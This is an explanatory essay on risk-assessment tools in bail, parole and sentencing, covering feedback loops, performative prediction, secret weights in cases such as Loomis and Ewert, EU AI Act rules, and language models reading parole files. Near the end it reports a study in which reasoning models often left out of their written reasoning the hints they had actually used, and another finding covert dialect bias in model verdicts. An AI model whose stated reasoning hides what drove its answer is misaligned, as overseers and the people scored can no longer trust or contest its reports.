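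*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* concludes that every method of filling in the missing outcomes rests on assumptions nobody can verify. Releasing some people by lottery is the only way to avoid those assumptions. The distortion certainly exists, because it follows from how the records are created, but its size has to be measured court by court. In New York it was noticeable but too small to overturn the main result.

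### When police records stand in for crime

Records of released people can also mislead, because arrests depend on policing as well as conduct. Policing seems to distort these records less for violence than for drug possession. Laqueur and Copus cite studies that compare arrests with victim surveys and suggest that the racial gap in arrests for violence mostly reflects who commits it.

A tool that counts returns to prison, as PATTERN does, can also treat a broken parole or probation rule as reoffending. Officers usually watch high-risk people more closely. Suppose 40% of people in both a high-risk and a low-risk group break a rule, and officers catch half of the rule-breakers in the high-risk group but only a quarter of those in the low-risk group. The recorded failure rates will be 20% and 10%, so the score will seem to have identified people who are twice as likely to fail, even though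 both groups broke rules at the same rate.

The economist Ilyana Kuziemko, in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (2013), cites a California study in which more than 80% of people sent back to prison for "technical" violations had an underlying criminal charge. Parole officers had used the violation because it was an easier way to return them. Although a charge is not a conviction, dropping all such returns from the data would probably hide a good deal of real crime.

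RisCanvi's stricter measure, which requires a new prison sentence, avoids much of this problem. Singh and Castillo warn that rearrest data can reinforce bias through feedback loops. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against such loops. Requiring a conviction weakens the loop but doesn't remove it, because courts can convict only people the police catch.

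### Runaway feedback in Oakland

The best-known demonstrations of a feedback loop come from software used to direct police patrols. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

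Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold such software, for each day of 2011. Police following it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. To test for feedback, they assumed officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already picked.

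Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple model to prove why this happens. One officer covers two areas. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

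Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If *s* is the share of visits that go to B, then B's expected share of the new balls is

0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)).

When visits are split evenly, 52.4% of the new balls are for B. That raises B's share of future visits, which raises its share of new balls further. In the long run the officer goes only to B, although B has only slightly more crime than A. If the two areas have exactly equal crime rates, the final split depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

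The police department can correct for this loop by discarding some of the crimes its officers discover from the data, in proportion to the time they spend in each area. If they spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the department should discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. This cancels out the extra discoveries that come from extra patrols. Crimes that residents report don't need this correction if residents everywhere report at the same rate, but it's doubtful that they do. Adding reported crimes without correcting the discovered ones weakens the loop but doesn't stop it.

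Neither study observed a police force caught in such a loop. The Markup (2021) points out that the Oakland study involved no predictions that police had used. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The company's founders also reported that in Los Angeles the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether software or human analysts chose the places to patrol. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't show that either was fair, since analysts often work from the same records as the software.

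The lesson for release decisions is weaker still. Ensign and colleagues believe that recidivism tools may have some of the same problems, but they did not model one. A high crime forecast brings more police to an area, which produces more data about it, whereas a high risk score keeps a person in custody, which produces less. An error in a release score is therefore more likely to persist than to keep growing. Supervision after release is more like policing, because a high score does bring closer monitoring. Even there, a feedback loop continues only if the tool is regularly retrained, and PATTERN's current weights still come from people released between 2009 and 2013.

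### When the rating changes the person

A high rating can also help cause the reoffending it predicts. Federal prisons score each new arrival and use fixed cut-offs to assign a security level. *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* (Chen and Shapiro, 2007) compares people just above and just below a cut-off, who have almost the same score but live under different conditions. Those in higher security were no less likely to reoffend and, if anything, reoffended more, though the samples were too small to estimate how much more.

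In *Unintended Consequences* (2009), Gerald Gaes and Scott Camp followed California men classified as level III on a four-level security scale. Officials had randomly sent some of them to level III prisons and others to the lowest-security prisons. Those sent to level III prisons returned to prison at a 31% higher rate than the others. Because the men had the same classification and were assigned at random, the difference must come from chance or from where they were held.

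These results bear on PATTERN because its developers derived much of it from BRAVO, the instrument the federal prison bureau uses to set security levels. Some facts that raise a man's risk score also help send him to a tougher prison. If the tougher prison makes him more likely to reoffend, a regression that leaves out prison conditions will attribute the whole increase to his record.

Where a man is held can also affect which courses he can take. If his prison has no places to offer, his PATTERN score partly reflects that shortage, though this does not establish how often the shortage changes anyone's risk level.

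Jail before trial affects later scores more directly, because it can add convictions to a person's record. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who had been assigned by chance to stricter or more lenient bail judges. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018), they found that detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Detention had no net effect on crime, because a fall in crime before trial offset a rise afterwards. In *The Heavy Costs of High Bail* (2016), Arpit Gupta, Christopher Hansman and Ethan Frenchman used a similar method in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh and found that setting money bail raised convictions by 12% and reoffending by 6% to 9%.

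The two studies differ on crime, but both found more convictions among detained defendants, and bail tools count convictions. Suppose a defendant pleads guilty to a misdemeanour because it is the quickest way out of jail. The next time police arrest him, the Public Safety Assessment will add a point to his score for that conviction, even if he would have won his case had he been released.

The effect of longer imprisonment is much less clear. Under Georgia's parole guidelines, people just on the high-risk side of a cut-off typically served over three months longer than those just on the other side. Kuziemko estimates that each extra month *reduced* the chance of a return to prison within three years by 1.3 percentage points. Rose and Shem-Tov (2021) found that a year of incarceration in North Carolina reduced the likelihood of reincarceration within three years of sentencing by 44%, and within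 eight years by 21%. However, because they measure from sentencing rather than release, part of the early reduction may come from people still being locked up.

Parole makes such results hard to interpret. People released from prison early usually have more time left to serve under supervision, so they have more chances to be sent back for breaking a rule. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, lists this "parole effect" among five things that can mislead researchers. He found significant problems in seven of the eight studies he could replicate, and his best estimate is that more incarceration in the United States today has no net effect on crime. There is decent evidence that harsher conditions do not help and may do harm, but the effect of longer terms remains unsettled.

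### What happened when Georgia took parole away

People may also try less hard if they can't earn an earlier release. A policy change in Georgia made it possible to test this. In 1997 the state's corrections department announced that anyone convicted from 1998 onward of certain offences, mostly assault and robbery, would have to serve at least 90% of their sentence.

The reform changed little for the average person convicted of these offences, because most already served close to 90% of their sentence. Before the reform, though, about a quarter served three-quarters of their sentence or less, and a tenth served about half or less. The reform removed the hope of such early release, and the head of the prison officers' union asked, "what carrot or stick is there for inmates?"

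Kuziemko measured how outcomes changed for this group after 1997, then subtracted the change among people convicted of other crimes, who could still get parole. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a statewide change in policing.

| | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to prison within three years | 21.9% | +6.5 points |
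| Disciplinary infractions a year | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| Programmes completed a year | 0.58 | −0.13 |

The increase in returns to prison is the best-supported result. It was about as large when Kuziemko compared the group only with people serving sentences of at least four years, and it also appeared when she counted reconvictions instead. Longer terms cannot easily explain the increase, because the group's time served rose by only about two months relative to that of the others.

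The results on conduct in prison are less certain. The figure for infractions leaves out the 2% of people with the highest rates. With everyone included, the increase is smaller and could be due to chance, although the share of people with at least one infraction rose clearly, by 2.4 percentage points. Prisons were getting better at recording completed programmes during these years, and the result for programme completion does not hold when the analysis allows for different trends in the two groups.

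The comparison group is the main weakness. People convicted of robbery or assault served about two years longer than the others on average, and something else may have changed for them in 1998. Evidence from Arizona makes this less worrying. Macdonald (2024), in *Truth in Sentencing, Incentives and Recidivism*, compared people on either side of the date when a similar law took effect there. Infractions rose by between 22% and 55%, enrolment in education fell by 24%, and reoffending rose by 4.8 percentage points. Macdonald's *Essays in the economics of crime* reports that judges had responded to the law by cutting sentences by about 20%. Time served therefore did not change, and the lost incentive is the most likely cause. Studies in two states found similar results using different methods, which is fairly strong evidence that the prospect of parole affects behaviour.

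Louisiana's law takes parole away from people whom TIGER rates moderate or high risk, and some of them have described losing hope. Georgia and Arizona took parole away for reasons other than risk scores. If people in Louisiana respond as prisoners in those states did, more of them will break rules, skip classes and reoffend. Their failures would then count as evidence in the next test of TIGER that the ratings were right.

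### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. In ordinary statistics, the data come from a fixed source, and a better model fits that source more closely, but here the source depends on the model. For a scoring rule θ, D(θ) is the pattern of people and outcomes that appears once officials use the rule.

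Refitting the rule to D(θ) gives a new rule, which produces new data, and so on. A rule is *performatively stable* if it is already the best fit to the data its own use creates, so refitting leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting settles on a stable rule if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. But a stable rule may not be the most accurate one available, let alone the one that leads to the least crime.

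An invented example shows why. Suppose a group of prisoners would reoffend at a rate of 20% if nobody rated them, but a higher rating means harsher conditions and less reason to try. If the tool predicts a rate *q*, the actual rate is

20% + 0.3q.

If the tool first predicts that 20% of people will reoffend, 26% do. After refitting, it predicts 26%, and 27.8% reoffend. The predicted and actual rates eventually settle at about 28.6%. An annual test would then find the tool perfectly calibrated, even though nearly a third of the reoffending happens because of the rating. If each point of predicted risk added a full point of reoffending instead of 0.3, the rate would rise by 20 points with each refit until everyone reoffended.

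A rating can also reduce the reoffending it predicts. TIGER's developers meant a moderate rating to bring extra help. Suppose half of a group would reoffend without help, and that help increases with the predicted rate, q, so that the actual rate is 50% − 0.5q. If the tool predicts 50%, only 25% will reoffend, and the prediction will look badly wrong only because the help worked. If the developers then refit the tool to these results, it will predict 25%, the prison will cut back the help, and reoffending will rise to 37.5%.

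Researchers can't derive the 0.3 or the −0.5 from the theory. They have to measure them by comparing people with nearly the same risk but different ratings, and PATTERN's cut points produce such people. A man with 39 points on the general scale and a low violent score can use his time credits without a petition, while a man with 40 needs one. If men at 40 reoffended much more often than men at 39, the rating would be a likely cause. Researchers would first have to check that the men at 39 hadn't lowered their scores by taking one more course.

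## Can a person challenge a score?

A federal prisoner with 40 points on PATTERN's general scale is one point away from low risk, so he has a good reason to check the sum. *Contestability* is a person's practical ability to see, understand, dispute and reverse a judgment like this one. A full challenge to a risk score has six steps:

1. Learn that a score exists and that officials are using it.
2. See the answers that went into it.
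3. Get a wrong answer corrected.
4. Dispute the weight the tool gives each answer.
5. Dispute whether the tool works for people like oneself.
6. Reach someone who can reverse the result.

Suppose the man has 40 points only because the prison never recorded a parenting course he finished. Since PATTERN's weights are public, he can show that the course is worth 3 points and that his correct level is low. If the weights were secret, he could prove the mistake but couldn't show that it changed his level. Proving a score wrong also doesn't help if nobody has the power to act on it. In Louisiana, the parole board can't hear a man whom TIGER rates moderate risk, even if every member thinks the rating is wrong.

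### One wrong answer in New York

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. New York's parole board denied him parole in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), by Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer Rodríguez wrote to for help, traces his score to question 19 on the form, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" A prison official had ticked yes. Rodríguez could see the answers but not their weights, which Northpointe treated as a trade secret, so he compared reports with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his on everything except question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale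 when staff changed his answer to that question from yes to no. This is good evidence that question 19 explains Rodríguez's score, but not proof, because a formula can give the same answer more weight for one person than for another.

It can also be hard to tell whether an answer is wrong. COMPAS already included the official disciplinary record, and question 19 also asked for the assessor's impression. Rodríguez found that some men who had been violent in the past two years had been given a "no" on that question.

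A rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that his answer should change. But no one reassessed him, even after he filed a formal grievance. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same high score, and the commissioners released him anyway.

He lost only six months to the mistake because the board did not have to follow the score. Many people would lose more, since people denied parole can wait from one to 15 years for their next hearing, according to Wang.

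### Secret weights in Wisconsin

The best-known American ruling on secret weights concerns a prison sentence rather than parole. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. Loomis got six years in prison, followed by five years under supervision.

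In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's argument that the secret weights behind his risk scores had denied him a sentence based on accurate information. Loomis had the same report as the judge, with the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers on topics such as his earlier arrests. The court reasoned that he could have corrected any wrong answers and used other facts to argue that the scores were too high.

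But Loomis couldn't dispute the weights, and this mattered when the two sides argued about gender. He believed COMPAS counted being male against him. The state replied that COMPAS assessed men and women the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court never established who was right. It allowed the use of gender anyway because it thought this made the scores more accurate.

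The ruling does bar judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Every report that includes COMPAS scores must carry a warning to the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest they rate too many minority defendants as high risk, that nobody has tested the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

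These warnings give a judge little to act on. A judge who learns that the weights are secret can't tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or as a 3. Nishi (2019), in *Privatizing Sentencing*, points out that when a state licenses a tool from a private company, judges, like defendants, have limited information about how it works.

The limits are also hard to enforce, because almost any judge could say afterwards that the score made no difference to the sentence, and a defendant has no way to test that. Loomis's judge listed "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" among his reasons for refusing probation. He later said he would have given the same sentence without them, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. The judge may well have been right, since Loomis's own lawyer said he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

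Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court whether relying on a secret score violates due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. SCOTUSblog's case file for *Loomis v. Wisconsin* shows that the justices asked for the federal government's view. In June 2017 they declined to hear the case, which left the question open for the rest of the country.

### Does the tool work for people like him?

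A tool can be accurate on average and still fail for a particular group. EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation, made this argument in a Massachusetts parole case, saying the LS/CMI tool was inappropriate for people who were juveniles when they committed their crimes.

The leading ruling on the problem is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life in federal prison, objected that the prison service was judging him with five psychological and statistical tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous prisoners. A majority of the court agreed that the service had broken a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to make sure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The majority held that this duty covers test scores as well as facts such as convictions, and that the service had known about the concern for years without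 properly checking.

This puts the burden on the prison service, which has the data. Unlike a prisoner, it can follow thousands of released people for five years to see whether a score works. In Wisconsin, a similar lack of testing led only to a warning in the judge's papers.

Still, Ewert's victory was narrow. The court declared that the service had breached its duty, but it did not find that the tools were biased or overturn any decision about him, and it rejected his constitutional claims. Two judges dissented, arguing that the statute requires accurate records rather than valid tests.

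Ewert's challenge also took almost two decades. *Ewert v. Canada*, from the Indigenous-led research centre Yellowhead Institute, describes how the correctional service admitted concerns early on and promised to get an outside opinion, but never did. The service closed his complaint in 2005, saying it would review its tools. Two years later, courts relied on that promised review to dismiss his case, but the service never completed the research.

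Canada has moved slowly since the ruling. The prison service has engaged the University of Regina to develop a risk assessment process informed by Indigenous perspectives. In 2022 the country's auditor general found that the service was placing Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security at twice the rate of other prisoners. Security placement uses a different scale from the five tools Ewert challenged. The gap is a reason to test that scale too, though it doesn't prove that any score is invalid.

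### What a parole board owes

American prisoners who apply for parole have weaker rights than Loomis had at sentencing. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives nobody a right to release before a valid sentence ends. If state law creates an expectation of parole, the board must give the prisoner a chance to be heard and, if it denies parole, tell him where he falls short. It doesn't have to specify the evidence behind its decision.

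In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), two California prisoners argued that no real evidence showed they were still dangerous. The Supreme Court held that a federal court may ask only whether the prisoners received the minimal procedures required, not whether the parole decision was correct.

A board can therefore probably rely on a miscalculated score and still satisfy the federal Constitution, as long as it holds a hearing and gives "high risk" as its reason. Neither ruling entitles a prisoner to see the tool's weights or to demand evidence that it works for people like him. Protection is thus weakest in corrections, the setting for which the Wisconsin court said tools like COMPAS were designed.

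States can require more. Since 2017, a New York regulation has required the parole board to explain any denial of release despite a favourable COMPAS score, so a low score can help a prisoner appeal. The board denied release to Adolfo Rodriguez in November 2020, and he argued that it had ignored or departed from COMPAS. The New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021) reversed the denial ten months later. A month before that reversal, the Supreme Court of the State of New York (2021), a trial court despite its name, granted a petition from another prisoner, Efrain Rodriguez. The issues it decided included COMPAS and the lack of detail in the board's reasons.

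A successful appeal normally leads to a new hearing rather than release. The regulation also does little for people whose scores are wrongly high, and would not have helped Glenn Rodríguez, because a board that follows a wrong score hasn't departed from it.

### What the European Union requires, and when

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Most release scores draw on a criminal record and leave the decision to an official, so the ban probably doesn't cover them.

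Instead, the act classes AI tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, so they are legal but regulated. (A points table that staff fill in by hand may not count as AI.) Developers must use data that represent the people the tool will score, which is close to what Ewert spent years demanding. They must also test the tool's accuracy, document how it works and design it so that the official in charge can disregard the result. Most of this documentation goes to regulators and the authorities using the tool. A prisoner has no general right to see it, although national bodies that protect fundamental rights can request it.

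Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* reproduces the part of the act that gives the prisoner a right of his own. A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the authority for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could show a prisoner how much his score mattered, but the article doesn't clearly entitle him to the weights, and it gives nobody the power to change the result.

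An explanation is also less useful if the answers behind the score are out of date. Catalan prisons are supposed to repeat the RisCanvi assessment every six months, but Singh and Castillo found that most prisoners waited longer and that complete assessments were reliably available only near the end of a sentence.

The EU has since changed the timetable. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the final version took effect on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the final version.

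| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for new reoffending tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for tools public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the delay covers both the duties for high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. It is doubtful that anyone can use this right before then.

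People scored by older tools may have to wait longer. A tool already in use before December 2027 comes under the act only when its design changes significantly or, if a public authority uses it, in August 2030. RisCanvi dates from 2009, so a Catalan prisoner may not benefit from the high-risk rules until 2030. The exemption also gives a prison service a reason to delay replacing a poor tool, because a new design would make the duties apply sooner.

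### When the score is the decision

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice weakened a defence that agencies often give for a score, which is that a human makes the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender had never seen the formula, so it could hardly explain it.

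The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. EU data protection law forbids such decisions unless a contract, a statute or the person's consent allows them. Even then, it requires safeguards, which generally include the right to have a human review the decision.

Loomis was in much the same position as the loan applicant, because the judge who sentenced him didn't know the formula Northpointe had used to score him. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't apply directly to European prisons, because a separate EU directive governs personal data in criminal justice. But that directive has a similar rule against fully automated decisions, so courts could apply the same reasoning.

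The result would depend on how much officials rely on the score. In Europe, Louisiana's rule that a moderate TIGER rating bars parole would almost certainly meet the test. Utah's bail scores probably would not, since judges there imposed cash bail in most cases where the tool advised release.

### The case for secrecy

Companies argue that nobody would pay to develop a good formula if rivals could copy it. The concern is fair, but courts can let a defendant's lawyers and experts inspect a formula while forbidding them to share it. Wexler gives an example from DNA analysis software. The developer of TrueAllele told courts that showing his code to the defence would let competitors copy it. The developer of its main rival, STRmix, offers defendants access under a protective order. It accepts that leaks are possible, and has still claimed 54% of the US market. Risk scores are a different business,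 but the comparison suggests that disclosure need not ruin a company.

In a 2025 case about another credit score, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The court also held that a company can't satisfy the duty to explain by handing over a complicated formula. Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk rule is attractive partly because most prisoners couldn't use such a formula to challenge their scores. The rule works as an automatic appeal for people who can't make their own.

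Disclosure can also settle arguments about what a tool does. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS. The score did not seem to change in a straight line with age, contrary to its creator's description. ProPublica's analysis had assumed a straight line. When Rudin and colleagues allowed for a curve, they concluded that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. Anyone with the formula could check whether their reconstruction is right.

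Secrecy is harder to defend when open models predict as well as secret ones. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched the accuracy of COMPAS on the Broward County data, about 65%, with a model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) compared models on records from Florida and Kentucky. As in the Catalan study, several models that a person could read and check predicted as well as complex ones. They also predicted better than COMPAS, and some fitted in a small table. Part of their advantage over COMPAS may come from using local data, because models trained in one state did not work as well in the other.

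The risk that people will game the score is a better argument for secrecy. Tax authorities don't publish whom they will audit, and a prison that publishes the points for each course encourages people to take the easiest ones. But secrecy helps only with items that people can manipulate, and most of PATTERN's weight is on age and criminal record, which they can't. COMPAS relies partly on what people say in an interview, and publishing its weights could encourage them to lie. The Public Safety Assessment avoids this problem because it needs no interview.

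Hiding the weights is also counterproductive if the prison wants people to change, because they can't work towards a lower score without knowing what lowers it. And the weights don't always stay hidden. Rodríguez worked out the importance of question 19 because he had been inside long enough to know people who would show him their reports. A prisoner who had just arrived, or who had no friends there, would not have had that help.

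## What changes when language models or continuous monitoring make the assessment?

Glenn Rodríguez traced his high COMPAS score to one answer by comparing forms with other prisoners. This worked because COMPAS asks everyone the same questions and scores the answers with the same formula. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, doesn't need a form. It can read a hearing transcript, a psychologist's report and a letter from the prisoner's sister, then write a recommendation.

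Prisons typically rescore people every six or twelve months, but some newer systems recalculate whenever the record changes. This doesn't require a language model, since a computer can add up an ordinary points score every night.

Language models and continuous monitoring are not yet common in release decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in use are traditional statistical scores. They could identify only one working tool that used more advanced machine learning, the one that produced the Pennsylvania parole forecasts.

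### Reading the file instead of the form

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Its billions of internal numbers are also called weights, but none of them is assigned to a fact about the person in the way that PATTERN assigns 7 points to an age band. How much an old robbery counts can depend on how the file describes it, what else the file contains and how officials word the question.

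The best reason to try language models is that fixed scores ignore so much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate the recorded facts that a tool uses from those that only a judge notices, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. A language model reading a transcript would pick up some of the second kind. They also point out that machine learning helps most with text, sound and video, whereas risk tools usually work from a short list of facts. This may be why complex models have often failed to beat simple ones at predicting crime. Free text is therefore a sensible place to look for improvement.

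A transcript also contains noise, meaning details that stand out but predict little. A language model may rate a man favorably because he speaks fluently about his remorse, a mistake that commissioners also make.

A language model can also give a percentage for a person's risk of reoffending, such as 30%, but nothing in how it generates text ensures that this figure is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of people given that score reoffend. Researchers could check this by running the model on the files of people released years ago and comparing its estimates with what happened. The model's training data would have to exclude news of those people's later arrests, or the test would partly measure memorization rather than prediction. The result would hold only for one version of the model and one set of instructions, so officials would need to repeat the test whenever either changed.

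Ordinary tools don't set much of an example here, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration. The studies do report how well the tools rank people by risk, which is usually measured by AUC. In one review, six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, and a language model would need to do better on the same people to justify the extra work.

A language model can produce a plain-English explanation of its recommendation, which Rodríguez never got from COMPAS. But the explanation may leave out what produced the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. A safer way to find out what mattered is to delete one sentence from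 the file and run the model again, many times if its answers vary. A prisoner could learn a lot this way, but only if he were given access to the model.

### One hundred and fifty parole cases

*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, a pilot study published in January 2026, compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with judges' decisions in 150 parole cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. This kind of comparison shows how often a model would have changed the decision, but not whether the change would have been an improvement.

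Suppose 45 of 150 applicants would reoffend if released, and the judges choose which 50 to release no better than they would by drawing lots. Model A selects the same 50 people. Model B also selects 50 people, but the judges released only 20 of them.

| | Judges and model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Released, would reoffend | 15 | 5 |
| Released, would not reoffend | 35 | 45 |
| Denied, would reoffend | 30 | 40 |
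| Denied, would not reoffend | 70 | 60 |
| Agreement with the judges | 100% | 60% |

Model B is better on every measure except agreement with the judges. In practice, researchers would know the outcomes for only the 50 people the judges released, so they could not fill in the rest of the table. Low agreement does not show that a model is good either, because a model that chose at random would also often disagree with the judges.

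High agreement is also easy to achieve when one answer is common. A program that always recommended denial would have matched about 80% of the New York parole board's decisions between 2012 and 2015. A sample of 150 cases is also small. If a model agreed with the judges in 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. If there were 50 cases for each type of offence, the margin for one type would be about 11 points, which could hide a large difference between how a model treats drug and sexual offences.

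Parole decisions often depend on the seriousness of the crime, so even a model that agreed with them perfectly might be reproducing judgments about punishment rather than predicting conduct after release. A proper test would need data on how people behaved after release, including those who had earlier been refused parole, as in Laqueur and Copus's New York study.

### Whom do the models trust?

Controlled experiments avoid part of this problem by changing one fact about an imaginary person and keeping the rest the same. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover, 2025) reports 43,200 simulations with five language models in five situations, some involving money. The simulations varied how competent, kind and honest the person seemed, along with details such as age, gender and religion.

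In most cases the models' trust rose with the three qualities that should matter, much as people's trust does. In some cases it also depended on age, religion or gender, especially where money was involved, and the models differed from one another. The first result offers limited reassurance about parole, because the experiment gave the models evidence of honesty in a short description, while a parole board has to work out whether a man who says he is honest is telling the truth.

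A person's dialect can affect how a language model judges them, even when nobody mentions their background. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested this by giving models short texts in African American English and standard American English, all unrelated to the crime, and asking for a verdict on each writer in an imaginary trial. The models convicted 69% of the writers who used African American English and 62% of those who used standard American English. When asked to choose between life in prison and death for murder, they chose death for 28% and 23%, respectively.

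The study tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which companies have long since replaced, so these percentages are out of date. The larger models showed less open prejudice but no less hidden prejudice, which is a reason to test newer ones rather than assume that the problem has gone. The models also judged people from a few lines of text, which is very different from making a recommendation based on a full file. Still, a model that reads transcripts can respond to a person's dialect, which PATTERN can't do because its form doesn't record it.

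### A model that checks the board

Parole hearings in California produce thousands of transcripts a year, each about 150 pages long, and hardly anyone reads them. Stanford researchers have proposed a different use for language models, which is to find the passages that a person should read. Graham Todd, Catalin Voss and Jenny Hong (2020) used two models to do this in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Parole Hearings using Language Models*.

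The researchers compared two language models, only one of which had extra training on parole hearings. For each passage, they measured how badly each model predicted the words. Both models predict odd grammar badly, so the researchers looked for passages that the parole model predicted unusually badly compared with the other model. These passages were strange for a parole hearing, not just strange English, and through them the researchers found some cases they considered important to review.

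When a model is used to find hearings that depart from a parole board's usual decisions, it is useful for the model to learn the board's habits. A mistake takes up some of a reviewer's time but doesn't deny a prisoner release. However, the method depends on the board being right most of the time. If commissioners were consistently too harsh on people who were young at the time of the crime, the model would treat a harsh decision about one of them as normal.

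Finding that kind of bias requires both the transcripts and data about the applicants. *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* (Johnson, 2025) reports on a lawsuit in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accuses California's prison department of blocking researchers' requests for records. The researchers wanted to examine racial and ethnic bias and build a tool to identify decisions worth reconsidering.

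When researchers used GPT models to measure characteristics of applicants' speech at hearings, those characteristics helped predict the board's decisions. Taking them into account also changed the apparent influence of race and of the crime, so an audit that left out the transcripts could overstate or understate the influence of race.

### Michigan's live classification

Michigan is trying constant updating. On 1 December 2026 its corrections department began testing a new system for assigning security levels in selected men's prisons. The department's announcement, reproduced in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, describes reviews that use real-time data instead of information collected on a schedule. The system does not decide who is released, but a prisoner's level affects how freely he can move and which courses he can take.

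One case from Michigan shows why that could help. Hakim Crampton, of the campaign group Citizens for Prison Reform, describes a man who was refused parole because the prison listed him as a gang member. When officials finally looked again, they found that he had had nothing to do with the gang for years. They removed the label, he joined a programme, and he got out. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) has only Crampton's account of the case, but the fault is a familiar one. Federal prisoners also lose credits when staff are late to recalculate a score. (A faster computer would not have helped the Michigan man if nobody had recorded that he had left the gang.)

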